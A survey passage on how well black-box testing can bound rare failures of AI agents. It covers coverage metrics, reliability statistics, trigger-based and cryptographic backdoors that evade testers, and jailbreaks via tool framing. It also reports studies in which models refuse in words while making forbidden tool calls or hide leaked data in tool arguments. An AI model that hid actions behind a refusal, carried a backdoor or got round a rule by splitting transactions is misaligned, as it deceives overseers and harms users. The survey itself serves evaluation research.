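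Vaandrager and colleagues assume that any extra states that bugs introduce lie within a few steps of some common scenario, which is closer to engineering practice. Their analysis of software for several internet security protocols offers preliminary support. If the assumption held for the account agent, a tester with 20 common scenarios could follow each with every pair of moves, which takes 50,000 conversations instead of billions. The assumption is a testing hypothesis in Bernot's sense. It is plausible for accidental faults, but a fault someone planted behind a long trigger would violate it.

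*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that black-box methods work well on real systems. Black-box checking, which Peled and colleagues proposed, builds a model of the system during testing. A learning program sends inputs to the system and uses the outputs to build a provisional state diagram. A second program searches the diagram for a violation of the specification. If it finds one, it tries the inputs that produce the violation on the real system, which either confirms the bug or shows that the diagram is wrong. If it finds none, further tests look for differences between the diagram and the system, and the learning program uses any difference to improve the diagram.

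Pellen and colleagues tried black-box checking on 77 models that earlier researchers had derived from real systems, including Bluetooth devices, servers for the SSH remote-login protocol and industrial controllers. The controllers came from a 2019 verification contest, and black-box checking found 94% of their violations of safety properties. When the method could learn the complete diagram, it found bugs with 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the whole diagram first. One controller had 3,966 states, but provisional diagrams averaging 29 states were enough to show that it violated five of its 17 required properties. On a subset of the systems, black-box checking needed an average of 260 queries per bug, compared with 1,498 tests for a conventional method that generated tests from the specification.

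These results are good evidence that a tester can refute a property without exploring most of a system. They are weaker evidence about agents, because all 77 models were deterministic and had a fixed list of inputs, and the researchers had formal specifications to check them against. The researchers also needed an adapter, a layer that translates between the specification's abstract symbols and the system's real messages. An adapter for the account agent would have to turn "report a double charge" into a sentence, and the choice between "duplicate" and "charged twice" could determine whether the agent deletes a record. The same abstract input would then produce different results, and the learner's diagram would be unreliable.

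The 94% result also does not guarantee that the systems in which the method found nothing are free of bugs. Pellen and colleagues write that nobody can be sure a learned model is correct without strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states. They present black-box checking as a way to find bugs quickly.

### Coverage measures for agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) is a framework for detecting whether an agent has become worse after a change. It defines five coverage measures designed specifically for agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

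| Dimension | What it measures | What the tester must see |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Share of the available tools that the agent has called | Tool trace |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tool calls, as a share of the estimated total | Tool trace |
| States | Number of distinct states visited, on a curve that flattens towards 1 | Tool outputs and the agent's stored variables |
| Boundaries | Share of extreme parameter values, such as a $0 refund, that the agent has used | Arguments in the tool trace |
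| Models | Share of the intended language models that the tester has tried | Which model is running |

Only the last is available to someone who sees just the replies. If the account agent's tests involve only lookups and refunds, its tool coverage is two out of three. A silent deletion would raise the true figure to three, but a tester reading the transcripts would still record two.

The denominators can be uncertain even with full traces. Nobody knows how many decision paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area from their sightings. If tests have revealed $d$ paths, of which $f_1$ appeared once and $f_2$ appeared twice, the estimated total is

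$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If testing has found 30 paths, 12 of them seen once and six seen twice, the estimated total is 42 and the estimated coverage is 71%. Finding one more path would lower that coverage to 69%, because another path seen only once suggests that more remain unseen. The formula also cannot account for behaviour locked behind a rare trigger. If an agent has taken the same few paths hundreds of times, the estimate will be close to full coverage whether or not such a trigger exists.

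It is also unclear whether higher coverage on these measures finds more faults. Bhardwaj asserts that it does, under mild conditions, and cites experiments as confirmation, but reports only how much the agents' running time and output length varied in them, not the number of faults found at different levels of coverage. In a later comparison of testing methods, the agents passed every trial, so there were no failures to find. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, and the evaluation did not include adversarial settings.

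*FLARE* (2026) provides some evidence from multi-agent systems. It uses coverage to guide automatic test generation, and it reached higher coverage than three other test generators. It also found failures that they missed, including 15 in which agents departed from their instructions and five in which they left out a tool call. These are mostly failures to do the job properly, though an agent that ignores its instructions could have an alignment problem. Since the study compared whole tools, features of FLARE other than coverage may explain some of the extra failures it found.

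The closest evidence on unsafe actions is *Who Tests the Testers?*, in which Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited three safety benchmarks for agents. They turned each benchmark's cases into a short list of rules and added the rules to an agent's instructions, so that the agent no longer failed the benchmark. They then had a language model work out sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, write a realistic user request for each and run the agent on 500 such cases per environment. They measured what the benchmark had left uncovered by the share of these cases in which the agent still acted unsafely.

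In one case, a user asked an agent to handle an invoice using the payment link in the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious email. Across three small models and 12 environments, the uncovered share ranged from 5.6% to 78%. Generating tests from sequences of tool calls exposed more unsafe behaviour than two simpler methods in 31 of 36 comparisons. This suggests that systematic exploration finds more safety failures, at least when the tester knows the agent's tools and can read its traces.

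The uncovered share depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In a simulated bank, it was 37.2% for the model Qwen3-32B and only 6.6% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to GPT-5's ability to apply the rules to new cases. GPT-5's figures across five environments ranged from 6.6% to 13.4%, which is similar to the error rate of the model that judged the runs, about 8.5%. As the researchers generated more tests, the uncovered share rose and then levelled off. This plateau may reflect the limits of the test generator, so the agent could still have undiscovered failures, and Chen and colleagues do not claim completeness.

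### What single-turn tests miss

Many safety tests send an agent one message and judge what it does. Such a test can trigger only faults one move from the starting state, so it would miss a fault that requires a specific sequence of six moves. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* suggests that later states may also be more dangerous, because an agent's own actions can bring its environment into a risky state, which may make further risky actions more likely.

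In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 365 harmful tasks for agents with tools such as a file system, a web browser or a database, turning each into a series of two to seven messages with the same harmful goal. Across six models, the rate at which agents completed the tasks rose by 16% on average. The increase ranged from 8.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test of 70 tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose as the conversations grew longer, even when the extra messages were unrelated to the harmful task.

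*Helpful to a Fault* reports a similar result for an automated tester that adapts each message to the agent's previous response. The tester got agents to complete substantially more illicit tasks than single prompts did. It also outperformed multi-turn methods designed for chatbots, so conversation length alone does not explain the result.

Single-turn scores are still informative about multi-turn performance. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tests chat models without tools, found a correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on single-turn and multi-turn tests. But one model ranked third on the single-turn test and eighth on the multi-turn test, so a buyer who relied on the single-turn ranking could choose badly.

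Ordinary conversations show the same weakness. *ToolTurns* (2026) gave agents 2,620 vague requests, each with two related follow-ups, and every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the original request. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), a black-box tester tested a driving assistant with deliberate strategies, such as piling up constraints on a route. It found at least three kinds of failure in 81.1% of its conversations, compared with 20.5% for a baseline whose failures came mostly in the early turns. Many of the failures were errors of competence, such as forgetting what the driver had said. For the account agent, though, forgetting that a customer had withdrawn a request could cause an unauthorised deletion.

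Multi-turn testing finds these faults without trying billions of combinations, which suggests that many of an agent's faults appear in conditions close to ordinary use. It gives little evidence of how many appear only in more unusual conditions, because testers can count only the faults they find. Testers may need more than the agent's replies to count even those, since Li and colleagues scored each run from the record of what the agent did.

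## What do many passed tests say about rare failures?

Suppose a tester holds 3,000 conversations with the account agent, checks the database after each one and finds no unauthorised deletion. The agent may still occasionally delete a record without authorisation, because 3,000 is a tiny share of the conversations it could have. But if the tester chose the conversations at random, they can calculate an upper limit on how often this happens.

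### The rule of three

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a randomly chosen conversation ends in a failure. One test misses the problem with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If the tests are independent, the probability that all $m$ of them miss it is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs this to be at most 0.05, which requires $m \geq \ln 20/\varepsilon$, or about $3/\varepsilon$ tests.

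By the same formula, if $m$ tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/m$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the account agent's failure rate is about 0.1%.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests all pass | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
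| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.97% | 30 million |

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5% of the time. The chance that the agent's failure rate is below 0.1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would lead to about 1,000 deletions in a million conversations.

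The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester reads only the replies and the agent mentions one in ten of its deletions, the tester sees a tenth of the failures, and the upper bound on the true failure rate from 3,000 clean transcripts rises to 1%.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because a common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that should fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. An engineer testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000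 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't save enough time. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure rate, which fell with each bug fixed. On that trend, the program would have met the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

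$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If we count conversations instead of hours, an account agent that has passed 3,000 tests without a failure has an even chance of handling another 3,000 conversations without one, but only a 0.3% chance of handling a million.

An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a more favourable belief. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed the claim before testing. They look for other evidence to justify such a belief, including a good record with similar products and mathematical proofs about the design, but find none strong enough for complex software.

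Testers of agents have one advantage over testers of aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. A company can likewise run thousands of simulated customers at once, so 300,000 tests of the account agent may be feasible. Judging the results may be harder. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an output is correct often makes a test much slower than normal operation.

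### Whose conversations?

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the kind of conversation the tester sampled. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary greatly from one user to another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in a different one.

Suppose the tester's simulated customers nearly always write "charged twice", while the company's billing page labels these charges "duplicate" and real customers copy that word. The wording that triggers the account agent's fault might appear in one test conversation in 10,000 but one real conversation in five. The bound of 0.1% would be correct for the simulated customers, but the agent would delete a record in 20% of its real conversations.

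Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this mismatch into a series of theorems. They concern a model that behaves safely except on certain "trigger" inputs, which are rare in testing and common in use. The simplest theorem is about a passive tester, who draws test inputs at random from a fixed source and sees only the outputs. The proof compares two models:

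1. One model is safe. The other behaves identically except on triggers, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a share $\delta$ of real ones.
2. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and triggers raise the unsafe model's average harm by $L$. In use, the two models' average harm therefore differs by $\delta L$.
3. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the $m$ test inputs is a trigger, and the tester sees the same results from either model.
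4. A tester in that position who has to estimate the harm will land nearer to the wrong model's figure at least half the time, if a coin toss decided which model to test. Each such estimate is off by at least half the gap, $\delta L/2$.

Multiplying these together gives a floor on the tester's average error. Whatever method the tester uses, for at least one of the two models the error is at least

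$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

In the billing example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and $\delta$ is 0.2. If every trigger leads to a deletion, $L$ is 1. When the true risk is either zero or 20%, the floor with 1,000 tests is $0.05 \times 0.905$, or about 4.5 percentage points. With 30,000 tests, it drops to 0.25 percentage points, because at least one test will probably have included a trigger.

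The theorem is sound, but it describes a tester who doesn't know what real inputs look like and never chooses one deliberately. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Engineers who know this can test the car in snow, just as someone who reads real customers' messages will soon try the word "duplicate". The mismatch between tests and real use is harder to remove if the trigger is some sign that the agent is not being tested, since every test might lack that sign.

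### Testers who choose their questions

Srivastava also considers an adaptive tester, who can send any input and choose each one in light of earlier answers. The proof scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random function, so that each new input has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger whatever the tester has learned. The tester's average error is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

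With the same 1,000 tests, this floor is about 0.002 percentage points, some 2,000 times lower than the passive one, because it contains $\varepsilon$ where the passive one has $\delta$. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare among real inputs as among test inputs, so the unsafe model does little harm in use. A tester who skipped the tests and reported zero risk would be wrong by only 0.01 percentage points on average. An error that small could still matter if the failure were catastrophic, but the theorem doesn't describe an agent that passes its tests and then fails often.

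Srivastava acknowledges this and says that the large gap requires someone in deployment to have information that the tester lacks, as if every customer knew a lock's combination and the tester didn't. The paper builds such a case with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Two parts chosen at random almost never match, but someone with the key can work backwards from any first part to a matching second part, so every input in deployment can be a trigger. According to the theorem, no tester with realistic computing time can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than by guessing.

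As Srivastava states, this result holds only if the tester cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any second part, compute the first and have a trigger. This condition is not quite enough, because some matches may be common knowledge, and the proof shows only that the tester cannot reverse the function, compute it or guess a match. In RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, the number 1 always maps to itself, so a tester could send the pair (1, 1) without knowing anything about the key.

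Earlier work on undetectable backdoors avoids both problems. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that someone can trigger with a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could add one to any model using digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input carries a valid signature. Cryptographers design signatures so that nobody without the private key can produce a valid one for a new message, even if they know how the check works. A black-box tester therefore has no practical way to find an input on which the altered model behaves differently.

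These constructions show that no black-box method can give a guarantee for every possible model. They are much weaker evidence about the account agent, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a signature check by accident. Srivastava says that the theorems concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Many deliberate backdoors may also lack such protection, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues for those that attackers plant by tampering with training data.

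### Does looking inside remove the limit?

Srivastava's last theorem gives the tester a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state and reports whether an input is a trigger. If the probe recognises a share $\alpha_1$ of triggers and clears a share $\alpha_0$ of ordinary inputs, its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. To estimate the average harm in use to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of missing by more, the theorem says that it is enough to collect

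$$m \geq \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from real use and as many from testing. If the probe is right about 90% of triggers and 90% of ordinary inputs, an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 62,000 of each.

The comparison with black-box testing is unfair because this tester has inputs from real use and the others had none. A tester with such inputs could run the agent on them and average the harm without a probe. Hoeffding's inequality, which the theorem's proof also uses, implies that 738 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy. The theorem also assumes a working probe exists, although building one for an unknown trigger may be the hardest part of the job.

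The proof also has an error in its correction for the probe's mistakes, which leaves out how many inputs the probe flags and how many it clears. Suppose 10% of real inputs are triggers, all of them cause harm and nothing else does. With the 90% probe, the paper's formula would converge to a harm rate of about 1.2% instead of 10%, however many inputs the tester collected. A corrected formula could fix this, but the theorem as stated does not show that internal access overcomes the limit.

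Access to a model's internals can also fail to reveal a planted backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, a developer who tampers with the randomness can hide a backdoor even from someone with the weights and all the training data. Internal access could still help in cases like the silent deletion, where the tester cannot use the replies to measure the harm.

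### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every passed test alike, but some passes are closer to failure than others. If the account agent would delete a record in one out of 50 repetitions of a conversation, it will usually pass a single test of that conversation. That conversation is still much more worrying than one that would lead to a deletion once in a billion repetitions.

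In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures that no test has yet produced. For each test query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it, fit a straight line and extend it. A line fitted to 1,000 queries can predict how likely the riskiest query among 100,000 is to produce the behaviour. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

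Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. In a separate experiment, they predicted how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. They warn that such answers might not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts, and the answers also may not match what an agent does with real tools.

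A tester with a text-only interface can use this method by repeating each query many times, if the replies reveal the behaviour. Jones and colleagues did this with 100 or 500 replies per query, but in most of their experiments they read the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which takes less computation.

The forecast depends on two assumptions: that test queries come from the same source as real ones, and that the line stays straight beyond the last test. The second is a regularity hypothesis in Bernot's sense, and it can fail. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose to illustrate a large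 error.

The forecast can fail badly when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set happens to lack. The highest test scores then come only from common inputs, and they can't be used to predict scores on the rare ones if the two are unrelated. This is the same problem as Srivastava's triggers, but without an adversary. Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its worst cases fall closer to the forecast's line. This reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold in a game where a model had to protect a password, and 14-fold in a simple navigation task. The training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't protect against a kind of input that nobody has thought of. A model may also learn to score well on the risk measure without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements that the training never used.

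### Making rare failures common

A tester who has the model's weights can estimate the rates of some rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to do this. The method alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version that fails often, then samples that version's replies. It weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate of harmful replies is $0.5/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000.

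Angell and colleagues could use this method to estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Under the rule of three, 500 clean samples from the original model would show only that the rate was below 0.6%. In general, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

Their results also show that a single passed test is weak evidence about a model whose replies are sampled. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests and took its most predictable reply to each. It complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. Rewording a request, without any trick, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful replies rose from about one in a million to 19% after a paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore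 be a poor guide to the rate for the next customer's wording.

The newest work, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), estimates the probabilities of far rarer events, down to one in a billion. Its method adjusts the model's weights step by step until the event is common enough to sample, while limiting how far the altered model drifts from the original. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On the small model GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were accurate to within about a factor of 16 in 95% of repeated runs, on average.

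The experiments used models of at most about 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true probability could be checked independently. This made the results unusually trustworthy but also far removed from an agent's real failures. Each estimate also applies to one fixed prompt, whereas customers write many different prompts, so a tester would still need to know which ones to expect.

### Testing on real conversations

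*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) addresses that problem by using real conversations between users and an earlier model. The researchers removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad responses as a forecast and compared it with the actual rate after release.

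Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

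For that release, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked almost as well as the simulation. This simpler forecast was more accurate in nine of the 20 categories, and the simulation was not better on average. The simulation did better where behaviour had changed, and those are the cases a developer most needs to know about before a release. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

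Outside testers rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For misaligned behaviour, the error was 2.5-fold when graders could read the model's reasoning and 3.1-fold when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is encouraging for text-only testing of chat models, but the researchers say agents would need a separate check.

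Using real conversations improves the choice of tests but doesn't change how many are needed to detect a failure that occurs at a given rate. The researchers set 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour, the same figure the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula for missed failures, such a simulation would miss it about 90% of the time.

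## Does refusing in words mean refusing in action?

Estimates of rare failures depend on testers being able to tell a failed test from a passed one. This is difficult when an agent may refuse a request in words but still carry it out. Suppose a tester poses as a manager and orders the account agent to delete a customer's old complaint. The agent replies that it cannot delete a record without the customer's confirmation, but it may have called the deletion tool before writing that reply. The transcript would not show the call, so most testers would record a pass.

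Some experiments give a model tools and compare its reply with its tool calls in the same run. That comparison matters most to someone testing a working agent through chat. Other experiments make the same request with and without tools, which shows whether tests of a chat model predict what an agent built on it will do.

### The GAP benchmark

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared models' replies with their tool calls in the same run. It tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5) in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, the model had four or five mock tools that returned invented records containing private details. Seven scenarios per field contained a forbidden request, such as one for patients' records. Some of these requests were direct,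 and others used a jailbreak, which is a message designed to get round a model's safety training, for example by asking it to play an "evil confidant". Two more scenarios per field contained legitimate requests.

The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts:

- The neutral prompt only asked the model to use its tools to help the user.
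- The safety-reinforcing prompt added instructions to check that each action was authorised, and to explain a refusal instead of calling a tool.
- The tool-encouraging prompt added instructions to call the relevant tools first and to use them proactively.

Half the requests named the tool to use and half described only the goal. Software blocked forbidden calls in a third of the runs, and in the rest it only logged them or was absent. Each combination ran three times, giving 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them in the forbidden scenarios.

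For a run $x$, let $F(x)$ be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempted, whether or not the software blocked them. Let $\text{refusal}(x)$ mean that the final reply contains a refusal, and $\text{private}(x)$ that it contains one of the planted private details. Then:

$$\text{tool-call-safe}(x) \iff F(x) = \emptyset$$

$$\text{text-safe}(x) \iff \text{refusal}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{private}(x)$$

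$$\text{GAP}(x) \iff \text{text-safe}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{tool-call-safe}(x)$$

In 219 of about 4,500 runs under the safety-reinforcing prompt, the model refused in words but also made a forbidden call. Every model did this at least once. But to judge how reliable a refusal is, a tester needs the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call. The table compares that share with the share of all runs that included a forbidden call.

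| Model and system prompt | Forbidden call, all runs | Forbidden call, runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, tool-encouraging | 84% | 79.3% |
| GLM-4.7, tool-encouraging | 85% | 53.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, tool-encouraging | 76% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool-encouraging | 26% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, safety-reinforcing | 62% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, safety-reinforcing | 5% | 1.0% |

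A refusal from Claude reduced the estimated chance of a forbidden tool call by more than two-thirds. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, a refusal from GPT-5.2 reduced the estimate only from 84% to about 79%. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply in place of a private detail but put the real value in the arguments of a tool call.

Many other violations were visible in the text. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call and then repeated private data in its reply in 46% of runs, and refused while making a forbidden call in 21%. Someone who read only the replies would have caught the leaks. For the other five models, leaks outnumbered misleading refusals by an even wider margin under that prompt. The benchmark therefore shows that refusals conceal some unsafe actions, at rates that differ greatly between models, but it doesn't show that most unsafe actions are invisible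 in conversation.

### What the benchmark counts as a refusal and a violation

A program classified replies as refusals by searching for word patterns, including phrases like "I cannot" and mentions of policy. A reply that mentions a data protection rule could match without declining anything. This may be one reason legal scenarios, where replies naturally mention confidentiality, produced 108 of the 219 cases. Cartagena and Teixeira checked the patterns against the judgments of GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models under test, and found 97.1% agreement. They call their rates conservative because the patterns had missed a refusal in 135 of the 140 disagreements. That is fair for the count of 219, but the 79.3% could move either way, because adding a missed refusal from a run with no forbidden call would lower it.

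The order of events also matters, because the program read the final reply, which the model wrote after all its tool calls. A model might open a patient's file, see that the contents were private and then refuse to pass them on. Exploration would produce this pattern of one look followed by a refusal, though Cartagena and Teixeira consider the 167 of 219 cases with exactly one forbidden call hard to explain that way. Whether such a case counts as a failure depends on the alignment property. A model that reads the file and keeps quiet has broken a rule against opening files without authorisation, but not a rule against disclosing them. The account agent's deletions can't be explained as exploration, because deleting a record doesn't reveal what is in it.

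The mock tools also returned everything they held, whatever the query, and in most fields any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. A real database would often check permissions first, and some models seem to have relied on that. In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning and resolved not to go along with it. It then argued that the tools "have their own access controls" and tried to read four production credentials. The blocking software was on during that run and stopped the calls. The safety of an agent that reasons like this depends on whether the tools it uses have working permission checks.

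False alarms are a smaller problem. The scoring rules flagged 147 of the 3,887 runs with legitimate requests, or 3.8%. The rate was zero for Claude and 14.2% for DeepSeek. In one case, DeepSeek needed to check a single logging setting but also requested the entire configuration. Correcting for these errors would not change the overall result, but DeepSeek's figures are less certain than the others.

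### Models that rarely use tools

Much of the difference between the models came from how often they used tools at all. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of the forbidden scenarios, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, and a run without tool calls is automatically tool-call-safe. Among runs with at least one call, only 24% of Claude's were safe, not far above the other models' 11% to 15%. DeepSeek used tools less when the prompt encouraged tool use, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and this raised its share of safe runs from 21% to 50%.

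Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls to make. Their adjustment may go too far, because it leaves out runs with no tool calls, and making no call is usually the right response when someone demands forbidden data. It would be more useful to check whether the model uses tools freely for legitimate requests. If it does, it is being selective when it holds back on harmful ones. If it holds back on both, it may just be bad at using tools.

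Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) made that comparison in *Before Retrieval Begins*, using a tool that fetches a web page. They gave models the same web address with either a harmful request or a request for a summary, and the models fetched the page less often when the request was harmful. Seven small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) fetched it for 95% to 100% of the summary requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. Three closed models fetched it for 93% to 99% of the summary requests and 21% to 44% of the harmful ones.

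The open models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their calls on harmful requests. Fetching a page changes nothing, so in some of those runs the model may have read the page and then declined to help. Runs without a call were not always safe. Mistral-7B made no call in 273 runs and gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5% of them.

### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* gave the models tools in every run, so it cannot show how the same models would have answered in plain chat. Several other studies can, although they differ in what they hold constant.

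*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested models on 1,040 pairs of prompts. Each pair stated the same harmful request once directly and once as a series of tool operations. With the tool wording, refusals fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models complied with more than half of some kinds of request, including fraud and discrimination, but kept refusing to produce hate speech, where the harm is in the words themselves. Fraud can be broken into steps that each look ordinary, so some of the drop may come from models failing to recognise the harm.

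In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompts and rules identical and changed only whether the model had tools. Their simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that presented the transfer as something like an internal adjustment. When a user asked for a $2,000 transfer, the model without tools replied that this exceeded the limit, while the model with tools made two transfers of $1,000.

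Mistral 7B, the other model in the study, broke no rules on plain requests but broke them on 76% of the ambiguous ones. In some text-only conditions, it also gave rule-breaking advice up to 18% of the time, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools. However, the tests with and without tools measure different things. A model without tools cannot transfer any money, so "I cannot transfer $2,000" would have been true whatever the rules were. The experiment shows that such a sentence poorly predicts what the model does once it can make transfers. It covered only two older models and one task, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

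Adding tools usually changes several things at once, and Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated them. They put harmful requests to eight open-weight models in stages:

1. The model had no tools and replied in ordinary chat.
2. The system prompt encouraged tool use, but there were still no tools.
3. The relevant tools were visible, but the instructions were to answer in prose.
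4. The instructions were to carry out the request with the tools.

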